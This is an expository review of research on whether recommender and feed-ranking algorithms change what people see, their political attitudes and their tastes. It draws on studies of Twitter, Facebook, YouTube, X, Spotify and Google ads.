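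According to other accounts, manipulation is hidden, or it subverts people's autonomy, or it bypasses their reason. Each has counterexamples. Nagging can be manipulative without being hidden. A politician with no faith who quotes scripture to win over religious voters manipulates them by relying on their ability to reason from what they hear.

The trickery account is hard to apply to recommenders. A ranking model has no opinion about how much fear a danger warrants, and its designers may not want to mislead anybody. On this account, a feed arguably can't manipulate people unless somebody uses it to trick them. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the trickery account, and some philosophers think influence is manipulative if whoever chose the method didn't care whether it would give people good reasons.

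By that standard, a feed ranked only by predicted replies could manipulate the voter in the hospital example even though she learned something true. If damaging facts about one candidate attract more replies than damaging facts about the other, she may see only the facts about the first and end up with accurate beliefs but a one-sided picture of the election. The app that introduced a grateful listener to jazz might also count as manipulative if it recommended the music only to increase listening time, which seems harder to accept.

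## How much does ranking change what people see?

A recommender can affect people only through what it shows them, so if ranking barely changed what they see, it could have little other effect. To measure how much it changes, researchers have to find out what similar people would have seen without ranking. The largest experiment on this was run on Twitter before it became X.

### Twitter's holdout

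Until 2016, Twitter's home timeline was a chronological feed. When the company introduced a ranked timeline that year, it randomly chose 1% of accounts worldwide to keep the old one. It randomly chose another 4% as a comparison group, who got the ranked timeline like everybody else. It assigned new accounts the same way, and every account stayed in its group permanently.

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used this holdout to study which politicians and news sources benefit from ranking. By then, the held-out group included nearly two million accounts that were active every day. Several of the researchers worked at Twitter, and the journal PNAS published their paper, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, in 2022.

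Held-out users saw posts and reposts from the accounts they followed. The ranked timeline reordered these and added some posts from accounts they didn't follow, such as posts that a followed account had liked. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of reordering and adding posts. Huszár and colleagues counted people in the comparison group as ranked users even when they switched to the latest posts on their phones. This probably makes the measured effect of ranking a little smaller.

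### The amplification ratio

To calculate amplification, the researchers pick a set of posts, such as all posts by one party's legislators. They count how many users in each group encountered at least one of those posts in a given period, such as a day. This count is the set's reach in that group. A user counts as encountering a post if at least half of it stays on their screen for half a second.

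Because the groups differ in size, the calculation uses the share of each group:

amplification = (share of ranked users reached ÷ share of held-out users reached − 1) × 100%

Suppose there are 1,000,000 held-out users and 4,000,000 ranked users. On one day, a party's posts reach 20,000 held-out users, or 2%, and 120,000 ranked users, or 3%. The amplification is 3 ÷ 2 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%, so a ranked user is 50% more likely to see something from that party. An amplification of 0% means the party reaches the same share of both groups, and a negative figure means ranking reduces its reach.

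Reach counts people rather than posts. Someone who sees ten of the party's posts counts the same as someone who sees one, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of anyone's feed the party takes up. It also doesn't adjust for time spent on Twitter. If users with ranked feeds spend longer there, they will see more of most things, and that may account for part of any party's amplification.

### Results by party and country

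Huszár and colleagues found 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They measured each party's reach within its own country between April and August 2020. All the parties reached more people in ranked timelines, and some gained over 200%, so the share of users they reached more than tripled.

They then compared the largest mainstream party on the left with the largest on the right in each country. Ranking amplified the party on the right more in six of the seven. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out senior members of the government made little difference to the results.

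Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to a common belief about social media. Being in government didn't consistently help or hurt a party.

Ranking amplified some individual politicians by as much as 400% and reduced the reach of others, but their amplification had no statistically significant association with their party. A party can still gain more than its rival when its individual members don't, because politicians share audiences. In the following example, each party has two politicians, each of whom reaches 10 in every 100 held-out users and 20 in every 100 ranked users.

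| | Held-out users who see either politician | Ranked users who see either politician | Each politician's amplification | The party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A: the same people see both politicians in either feed | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Party B: the same people see both in the chronological feed, different people in the ranked feed | 10 in 100 | 40 in 100 | 100% | 300% |

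Nobody has established why the right gained more. Huszár and colleagues mention that parties use Twitter in different ways, which may affect how many responses their posts get. The results therefore don't show that the ranking model favoured conservative opinions as such.

The effects were much smaller for US news, measured on about 100 million posts that linked to articles. Based on political ratings from AllSides, ranking amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. Sources that AllSides rates as "Left" gained 12% overall, though Vox gained 16% and BuzzFeed News lost 2%. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left gained noticeably less than most other categories, so the size of the gap between left and right depends partly on who labels the sources.

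### Facebook's tests without ranking

Facebook has also tested removing ranking. Outsiders know about these tests mainly from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, reported that in a February 2018 test, a researcher turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users.

According to the passages quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), users without the algorithm saw more posts from Facebook Groups and twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on the post. They hid 50% more posts than usual and engaged less. But they spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting, so they saw more advertisements and Facebook earned more money.

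The extra posts from unfollowed pages show that "unranked" can mean different things on different platforms. On Twitter, held-out users saw only advertisements and posts or reposts from accounts they followed. Facebook's pool of possible posts included a lot of material that its ranking normally pushed far down because users complained about it, and switching off the ranking brought that material back.

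An earlier internal report, from 2014, was titled "Feed ranking is good". ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), which summarizes reporting by the Washington Post, reports that people who could turn the ranking off spent less time in their feeds, posted less and logged in less often. This seems to conflict with the extra scrolling in 2018. Perhaps people search harder for good posts at first and visit less later. Techdirt suggested that annoyed users might eventually leave.

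In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee argued that ranking also changes whom people befriend, because accepting a friend request from someone you have little in common with has almost no downside if the software hides their posts. Some colleagues disagreed. If the employee was right, though, Facebook's tests put unranked feeds at a disadvantage, because they removed the ranking but left people with friend lists they had built while relying on it.

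The leaked tests consistently indicate that ranking substantially changes what people see on Facebook and how they respond. They are weaker evidence than Twitter's holdout because they are known mostly through journalists' summaries, without the confidence intervals or methods needed to check them.

### Separating the recommender from the viewer on YouTube

YouTube viewers pick videos from lists of recommendations, so a person's viewing history depends on both their own choices and what the recommender showed them. Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't separate the two. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. That person might have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommendation didn't cause them to look at hats.

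Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, developed a way around this that doesn't need YouTube's cooperation. They started with the desktop browsing records of a large panel of Americans and selected 125 people, 32 of whom watched mostly centrist news channels and 93 of whom watched far-right ones to varying degrees. For each person they then ran an experiment in two phases:

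1. Four bots, each logged in to YouTube, watch the same 60 videos that the person watched. The recommender now has the same information about all four.
2. One bot goes on to watch the next 60 videos in the person's real history. The other three only follow recommendations. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, another picks randomly from the sidebar, and another picks randomly from the homepage.

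The researchers gave every video a partisanship score based on its channel, then calculated

user's preference = partisanship of the real history − partisanship of the recommended path

For example, if the real history averages 0.12 and the recommended path averages 0.07, the difference of 0.05 counts as the person's own preference for partisan videos.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that viewing mostly reflected people's preferences and that the recommender had, if anything, a moderating effect.

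In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots that had watched 120.

These results count against the idea that a viewer who passively accepts YouTube's suggestions will drift towards extremes, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. They don't show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender, because the comparison is with a bot that accepts every suggestion. The real histories also include videos that people found through recommendations, and the recommender may have helped to form their tastes earlier, but the subtraction attributes any such influence to the user.

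### Test accounts on X

Researchers without access to X's data can create their own accounts and record what X shows them. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 such accounts from early October to mid-November 2024, around the US presidential election. They divided the accounts into four equal groups, which followed left-leaning news outlets and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced mix, or nobody. None of the accounts liked or replied to anything, so that differences in behaviour couldn't explain differences in the feeds.

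For the accounts that followed somebody, 56–62% of the posts in the For You feed came from users they didn't follow. X chose every post for the accounts that followed nobody. Among the 20 authors it showed these accounts most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%, with posts near the top of the feed counting for more.

A chronological feed doesn't include posts from strangers, so Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts as the baseline for the partisan ones. Left-leaning accounts saw more posts from left-leaning authors and fewer from right-leaning ones, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. On average, authors whom X boosted in left-leaning feeds got about 37% more exposure there than in balanced feeds, and the figure was 30% for right-leaning feeds. These percentages measure how much X adapts to a user's follows. They don't mean the same thing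 as the percentages from Twitter's holdout, because all the feeds here were ranked.

Accounts that never respond to anything are unlike most people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had the language model GPT-4o operate 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas based on census and survey data and gave each to 80 accounts. For every post, the model decided whether someone with that persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account had four sessions a day in For You and four in Following, the chronological feed.

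The ranked feed had larger shares of political, toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. The share of left-leaning posts was not significantly larger overall, and right-leaning personas saw fewer of them in the ranked feed.

The amplification figures in this audit can't be compared with those from the Twitter study, such as the 167% for Canada's Conservatives. Morosini and colleagues calculated the share of posts in a feed, while the Twitter study counted people who saw at least one post. A party can double its reach by the second measure and still make up a small part of everybody's feed.

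They also changed the age, gender or location available to X, while keeping each persona's behaviour the same. The average effects were mostly close to zero, because the same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another.

Test accounts give researchers control over behaviour, but *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) warns that results from them may not hold for real people. For instance, a language model imitating a conservative retiree may produce a caricature. Reassuringly, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts in feeds collected from real users in 2023. It also found that the ranking demoted traditional news outlets. This fits with an earlier audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023),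 in which news outlets were much more prominent in people's chronological timelines than in their ranked ones.

### Comparing users and comparing platforms

Twitter's holdout compares users with and without ranking on a platform where nearly everybody has it, so the result doesn't measure how Twitter would differ if nobody had ranking.

One reason is that the groups affect each other. Suppose a user with a ranked feed reposts something they found because the software put it at the top. A follower in the held-out group then sees the repost in their chronological feed, but might never have seen it if nobody had ranking. Statisticians call this interference, and it violates the standard assumption that one person's result doesn't depend on which group other people are in. Huszár and colleagues expect interference to make the two groups' feeds more alike, so their figures probably underestimate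 the effect of ranking.

Authors also adapt to the feed that most of their readers have. If ranking rewards angry posts, people who want attention may write more of them, and held-out users will see those as well. Here is an invented example:

| Situation | Angry posts as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Nobody on the platform has ranking | 10% |
| A held-out user, when nearly everybody else has ranking | 20% |
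| A ranked user on the same platform | 25% |

The holdout shows a difference of 5 percentage points, but introducing ranking raised the share of angry posts by 15 points for most users. A holdout can also understate the benefits of ranking. If spammers give up because ranking buries their posts, held-out users see less spam in their chronological feed than they would on a platform without ranking.

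Chronological feeds also reflect earlier recommendations, because recommendations influence whom users follow. Twitter's held-out users never had a ranked home timeline, but they still received "Who to follow" suggestions and personalized notifications, search results and trends. In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, the personas chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts. Gauthier and colleagues found that after the ranking was gone, users kept following accounts they had discovered through X's ranked feed.

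Twitter also changed its ranked timeline during the experiment, using differences between the holdout group and the other users to improve it. The results from 2020 therefore describe that year's version, which already included some of these adjustments.

A platform could reduce interference by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same feed, so that most of the reposts people see come from others in their group. This wouldn't fully remove interference through authors, because a politician or a newspaper writes for readers in many clusters at once. To measure how authors respond to ranking, a platform would have to change the feed for a whole country or language community and wait for people to change what they write and whom they follow.

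## Does switching a feed algorithm on or off change political attitudes?

Changing how a feed is ranked changes what people see, but it doesn't always change their political attitudes. Around the 2020 US presidential election, researchers altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of people for three months and found almost no effect on political attitudes. Three years later, another group found that switching from X's chronological feed to its ranked feed changed users' opinions on several issues, but switching in the other direction had no detectable effect.

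### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta ran the 2020 experiments with 17 academics, led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the academics chose the research questions and had the final say over what they wrote. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to evaluate the collaboration. Wagner considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

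Meta invited users to take part through a message at the top of their feeds. Those who agreed answered up to five surveys. From 24 September to 23 December, Meta changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants and left the usual ranking in place for the rest. Three of the experiments concern us here:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave people a chronological feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.
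- The same team ran *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), which removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds.
- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. They pushed posts from like-minded sources down the feed. A source is like-minded if it is a friend who shares the user's political leaning, or a page or group whose audience does, as estimated by Facebook's software.

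All three changed what people saw on Facebook:

| | Usual ranking | Chronological feed | No reshares | Like-minded sources pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of posts from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources, compared with the usual ranking | – | 69% more | 31% less | 28% less, by a narrower definition |
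| Time on Facebook, compared with the usual ranking | – | about 21% less | about 5% less | no significant change |

The researchers compared participants' time on Facebook with that of the average American who used it at least monthly. People with the usual ranking spent 73% more time than that average, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological group spent 79% as much time on Facebook as the group with the usual ranking (1.37 ÷ 1.73). Some of the lost time went to other platforms. Iyer reports that the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok, or about two extra hours over the whole study.

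On Facebook, the chronological feed also showed people 15% more political content and 43% less uncivil content. Removing reshares cut the proportion of political news by more than half.

None of this detectably changed people's political attitudes. The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge. Removing reshares didn't significantly change attitudes either. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant change in any of the eight outcomes they measured, including ideological extremity, views of the candidates and belief in false claims about the election. They also found no effects in 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as strong conservatives or people with low digital literacy.

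The one exception was that participants who saw no reshares knew less about recent news than those who did, probably because they had been getting much of their news from reshares. The researchers were unsure how far this result applies to Facebook users in general. Knowing less about the news is a change in belief, so it counts against the effect claim, though it is not a very surprising one.

### How small an effect could these experiments have missed?

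Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight outcomes, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. The eighth estimate, 0.056, was less precise and suggested that people who saw less like-minded content became slightly more consistent in voting for and approving of their own side's candidates, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect.

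For affective polarization, the smallest effect they expected to be able to detect was 0.019 standard deviations. According to *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. An effect just below the limit of detection would therefore equal about nine months of the national rise. If a feed had an effect of that size every three months and the effects added up, it could account for the entire trend. The effects might not add up, though, because people may adjust to a new feed within weeks and then stop changing.

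The experiments show that changing the feed for three months does not make a typical user noticeably less polarized. They provide much less evidence about how years of ranking had already affected the same people. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use, although they found no difference between recent and long-time users.

There are also more ordinary reasons to expect little change. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, an average participant with the usual ranking saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. With the altered feed, the average was 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of these posts were not about politics, and people also heard about the election from television, friends and other websites. A presidential campaign is probably a hard time to change anybody's mind. Participants also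 responded at a higher rate than before to the posts they still saw from like-minded sources, which undid a little of the change.

The chronological feed contained less incivility but more material from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these two differences could have cancelled out. If the first made people less hostile to the other party and the second made them more hostile, the average effect could be close to zero even though both kinds of content mattered.

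All three experiments took away something people were used to. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it because they worried that increasing it could make people more polarized. They point out that more like-minded content could polarize people even if less of it doesn't depolarize them.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

Another objection concerns the ranked feed used as the comparison. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election because it was worried about false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these changes coincided with the chronological-feed experiment and that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported them.

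Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. (The 69% in the table is the same difference, measured relative to the ranked feed.) Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of this difference, so it may not mean that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. They used a separate Meta dataset that records how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. From election day until early March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the surrounding year, a drop they attribute to the emergency changes.

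As a rough calculation, suppose the 24% drop had affected the ranked feed throughout the experiment. Without that drop, the chronological feed would have contained 1.69 × 0.76 = 1.28 times as much untrustworthy content as the ranked feed, a difference of 28% instead of 69%. The real correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment. But if false stories surged after the election, the emergency changes may have removed more than the measured 24%. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

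Guess and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, writing that the results might have been different if the comparison had used another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues quote this caveat but don't think it is enough, because the ranking changed in the middle of the study and readers had no way of knowing that.

It seems to me a fair criticism of the exposure results, but what it implies for attitudes is less clear.

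The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked feed. If Facebook's ordinary ranking affects opinions partly by spreading unreliable stories, an experiment in those months would tend to miss that effect. Bagchi and colleagues add that researchers register their plans in advance while platforms don't, so a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its algorithm to look better. They don't claim that Meta did this.

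### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Experiments that add slanted content avoid one weakness of the Meta studies. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos. The researchers varied whether the site's recommendations on a policy issue were balanced or leaned towards one side. Even strong slants had only limited effects on people's views of the issue.

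Liu and colleagues controlled the recommendations and watched real people choose among them, so they could measure opinions directly, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues couldn't do with bots. Their results make it unlikely that a short spell of one-sided recommendations turns ordinary viewers into partisans. But the participants knew they were in a study, and the exposure was brief. They also couldn't build up subscriptions on the site and had no reason to return to it, so effects that depend on those habits could not have appeared.

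### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment on X, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between For You, the ranked feed, and Following, the chronological one. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they normally used. It then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the last one.

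About three quarters of them had started on the ranked feed, so chance produced four groups:

- 580 people switched from chronological to ranked
- 626 stayed on chronological
- 1,841 switched from ranked to chronological
- 1,918 stayed on ranked

Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of switching the algorithm on, and comparing the last two gives the effect of switching it off. The main estimates are intention-to-treat, so they include people who didn't stick to their assigned feed. About 85% said they stuck to it most or all of the time.

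Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of attitudes to policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would make someone in the middle of the sample more conservative than about 55% of it. All three topics in the index moved. People gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime (0.11), were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.08), and became more sympathetic to the Kremlin's position on the war in Ukraine (0.12). People also used X more.

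Party identity and affective polarization didn't change in either experiment. People can evidently come to care more about immigration without switching parties or liking the other side less. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are too settled to change in a few weeks. However, other researchers have changed affective polarization by re-ranking posts by content.

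Most of the shift in attitudes seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the pattern is real, the feed mostly moved people further in the direction they already leaned.

These changes in attitudes came from software that only displayed posts. If the result holds up, it is direct evidence against the effect claim.

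### What the ranked feed contained

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the liberal share barely differed, at 33.0% and 32.0%. Posts by political activists were more common in the ranked feed (27.3% compared with 21.5%), and posts by news outlets were less common (11.3% compared with 26.7%).

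Even in the ranked feed, liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, probably because the sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. It is a little surprising that a difference of under three percentage points in conservative content could shift opinions. The large fall in news coverage may also have contributed, or the conservative posts that ranking selected may have been unusually persuasive. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because switching feeds changes both the amount of news and the selection of political posts.

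People's choices about whom to follow offer another explanation. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, those who switched the algorithm on followed 0.18 standard deviations more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed. There was no similar increase for liberal accounts or news outlets.

This affects the chronological feed too. At the end of the study, Following would have shown people who had spent seven weeks in For You 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

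### Why did switching the algorithm off do nothing?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to these follows, which keep activists' posts in people's feeds after the ranking is turned off, so their opinions stay the same. This would also explain why the chronological-feed experiment at Meta found no change in attitudes, since its participants had all used the ranked feeds before.

The asymmetry appears to be real. Finding a statistically significant effect in one group but not in another isn't enough to show that the groups differ, but the estimate for switching off is the more precise of the two, because more than three times as many people took part in that comparison. Switching the algorithm off moved the overall index by 0.02 standard deviations, and the published P-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the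 estimate should have been about −0.12, far outside that interval.

The estimate for switching the algorithm on comes from a comparison of only 1,206 people. Chance can produce fairly large errors in a sample that small, and a result that reaches significance is more likely to be too big than too small. The researchers also asked about policy and current news only in the final survey, so they could check that the groups started with similar party loyalties but not with similar views on Ukraine. The true effect could easily be half of 0.12, which would still be larger than any opposite effect consistent with the other comparison.

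The raw results for all four groups are informative:

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican policy priorities chosen | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

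After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed and people who had left it both had political attitudes much like those of people who had used it all along. We would expect this if the ranked feed changes attitudes fairly quickly, has little further effect, and the change lasts after people leave the feed.

But people weren't randomly assigned to their starting feed. For You was the default, so those on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were somewhat older and more educated, and more of them used X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two starting groups matched on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. They also estimated from each person's background how likely that person was to have started on the chronological feed, and found that this likelihood didn't predict how strongly the person reacted.

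These checks cover only what the surveys recorded. Gauthier and colleagues note, for example, that people who want more control over what they see might choose the chronological feed and also react differently when paid to give it up. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raised the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), which collected reactions from four outside experts. Laspra said personality and strong political predispositions could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

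Another problem with calling the effect one of "initial exposure" is that the ranked feed was the default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used it before. If its effects last, those people should already have shown some of them, and switching it back on should have changed less. Perhaps they had left it too quickly to follow many new accounts, or perhaps X's ranking had changed since then.

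Random assignment provides reasonably strong evidence that switching the algorithm on led people to follow new accounts. It is less clear that those follows caused the change in opinions, since someone whose views on immigration have hardened may start following conservative activists for that reason. The researchers also did not observe the full sequence in the same people. One group followed new accounts after switching the algorithm on, and a different group kept following the same accounts after switching it off.

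A stronger test would be to switch a randomly chosen group to the ranked feed, move half of them back after two months, and see whether their opinions returned to where they started. The test could also remove the accounts people had followed during those two months. If their opinions then drifted back, the follows would probably be why the change had lasted.

### How far the results extend

The four experts who spoke to Science Media Centre Spain mostly praised the study's methods but questioned how far its findings apply. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, said seven weeks is too short to reveal the effects of years of use. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, noted that X keeps changing its algorithm and that nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thought the conservative direction of the effect might be specific to the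 United States in 2023. In his view, the algorithm promotes whatever gets engagement, which happened to be conservative content there but could be something else elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues also think the owner's preferences may matter, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

We should be equally careful about applying the explanation to Facebook. X's ranked feed shows people many posts from strangers, whom they can then follow. In 2020, Facebook's feed consisted mostly of friends, pages and groups people had already chosen, so it offered fewer chances to pick up new sources. The explanation fits the results from Meta, and Gauthier and colleagues note that it also fits experiments in which people who left Facebook altogether did change politically. But nobody has published the matching experiment on Facebook, which would give a ranked feed to people who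 have never had one.

New users would be the best people to study, because they haven't yet chosen a feed or followed anyone on a recommender's advice. Díaz Catalán pointed out that we can't learn anything about them from the X experiment. Twitter's holdout did include new accounts, but Huszár and colleagues used it to measure what people saw, not whether their political attitudes changed.

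## Do tastes and habits change, and do the changes last?

A feed may influence which podcasts people try or how late they stay up watching videos more than it influences their political opinions. Companies test such things constantly. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which draws on that workshop, they report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. A two-week test only shows what people do while their feed is different, so it can't show whether the people themselves are different afterwards.

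### Podcasts on Spotify

In 2019 Spotify wanted more of its users to try podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the app. From 18 April to 2 May, they all had a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of the same age group, gender and country. The experiment compares more personalized recommendations with less personalized ones.

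People with the personalized row played 28.9% more podcasts. The base was very low, at 0.077 plays per user, so this amounts to about one extra play for every 45 users. The increase came from more people trying a podcast, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

The researchers also measured how varied each person's listening was, using Shannon entropy:

H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

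Holtz and colleagues measured the diversity of each person's podcast listening by its entropy, −Σ s ln s, where each s is the share of the person's plays in one category, such as comedy or true crime. An equal split between two categories scores 0.69, and a 90–10 split scores 0.33. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower for those shown a personalized row of podcasts than for those shown the comparison row. This comparison isn't fully randomized, because the row also affected who became a listener. But Holtz and colleagues estimated that entropy also fell among people who would have listened with either row. Different people's listening also became less alike.

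Some of the difference appeared outside the home screen, in parts of the app the experiment hadn't altered. People with the personalized row played 10.5% more podcasts there, and their choices were 3.3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues suggested that recommendations might therefore affect preferences. However, people who discover a show on the home screen and later return to it through their library would produce the same pattern without a change in taste.

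The follow-up data support the second explanation. After 2 May, Spotify stopped treating the groups differently, and both received almost the same number of podcast recommendations. By 17 July, the differences in how much people played and how varied their listening was had shrunk sharply or disappeared, on the home screen and elsewhere. The researchers conclude in an appendix that brief exposure to personalized recommendations doesn't seem to change what people later seek out.

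The experiment changed exposure and behaviour, but eleven weeks of follow-up showed no sign of a lasting change in taste. The treatment was also weak, because the row disappeared as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, and more than nine in ten users never played one during the experiment. Years of personalized listening could have effects that two weeks of a single row did not.

### Treating people differently, then the same

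When two groups see different feeds, they may behave differently because of what is on the screen or because the people themselves have changed. Showing both groups the same thing rules out the first explanation. Google designed experiments to do this, and Spotify did it more or less by accident.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they studied the advertisements on Google's search page. They wanted to know whether the ads people had seen in the past affected their readiness to click on ads later. Their experiments had three steps:

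1. Both groups see the usual ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group sees something different, such as more ads or ads ranked by another method, usually for about three months.
3. Both groups see the usual ads again.

Any difference in the third step must come from what people saw in the second, apart from chance. Here are some invented figures for clicks per 1,000 ads:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
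|---|---|---|---|
| Group that gets extra, less relevant ads in step 2 | 50 | 38 | 45 |
| Group that always gets the usual ads | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An ordinary experiment would stop after step 2 and measure a loss of 12 clicks. The third step shows that about 5 of those clicks were lost because the users had changed, and the other 7 because the extra ads were worse.

The long experiment gives an answer only after several months, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a comparison they could make every day. Each day they picked a new random group of users who normally saw the usual ads, and showed them the altered ads for that day only. These users saw the same kind of ads as the group in the long experiment, but nearly all their previous experience was with the usual ones. The difference between the two groups each day shows a change in users as it develops.

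In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) followed ten changes to the number of ads or how Google ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The paper attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads that people had previously viewed or clicked, with good ads making them more willing to click and bad ads less willing. Quality here means how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were.

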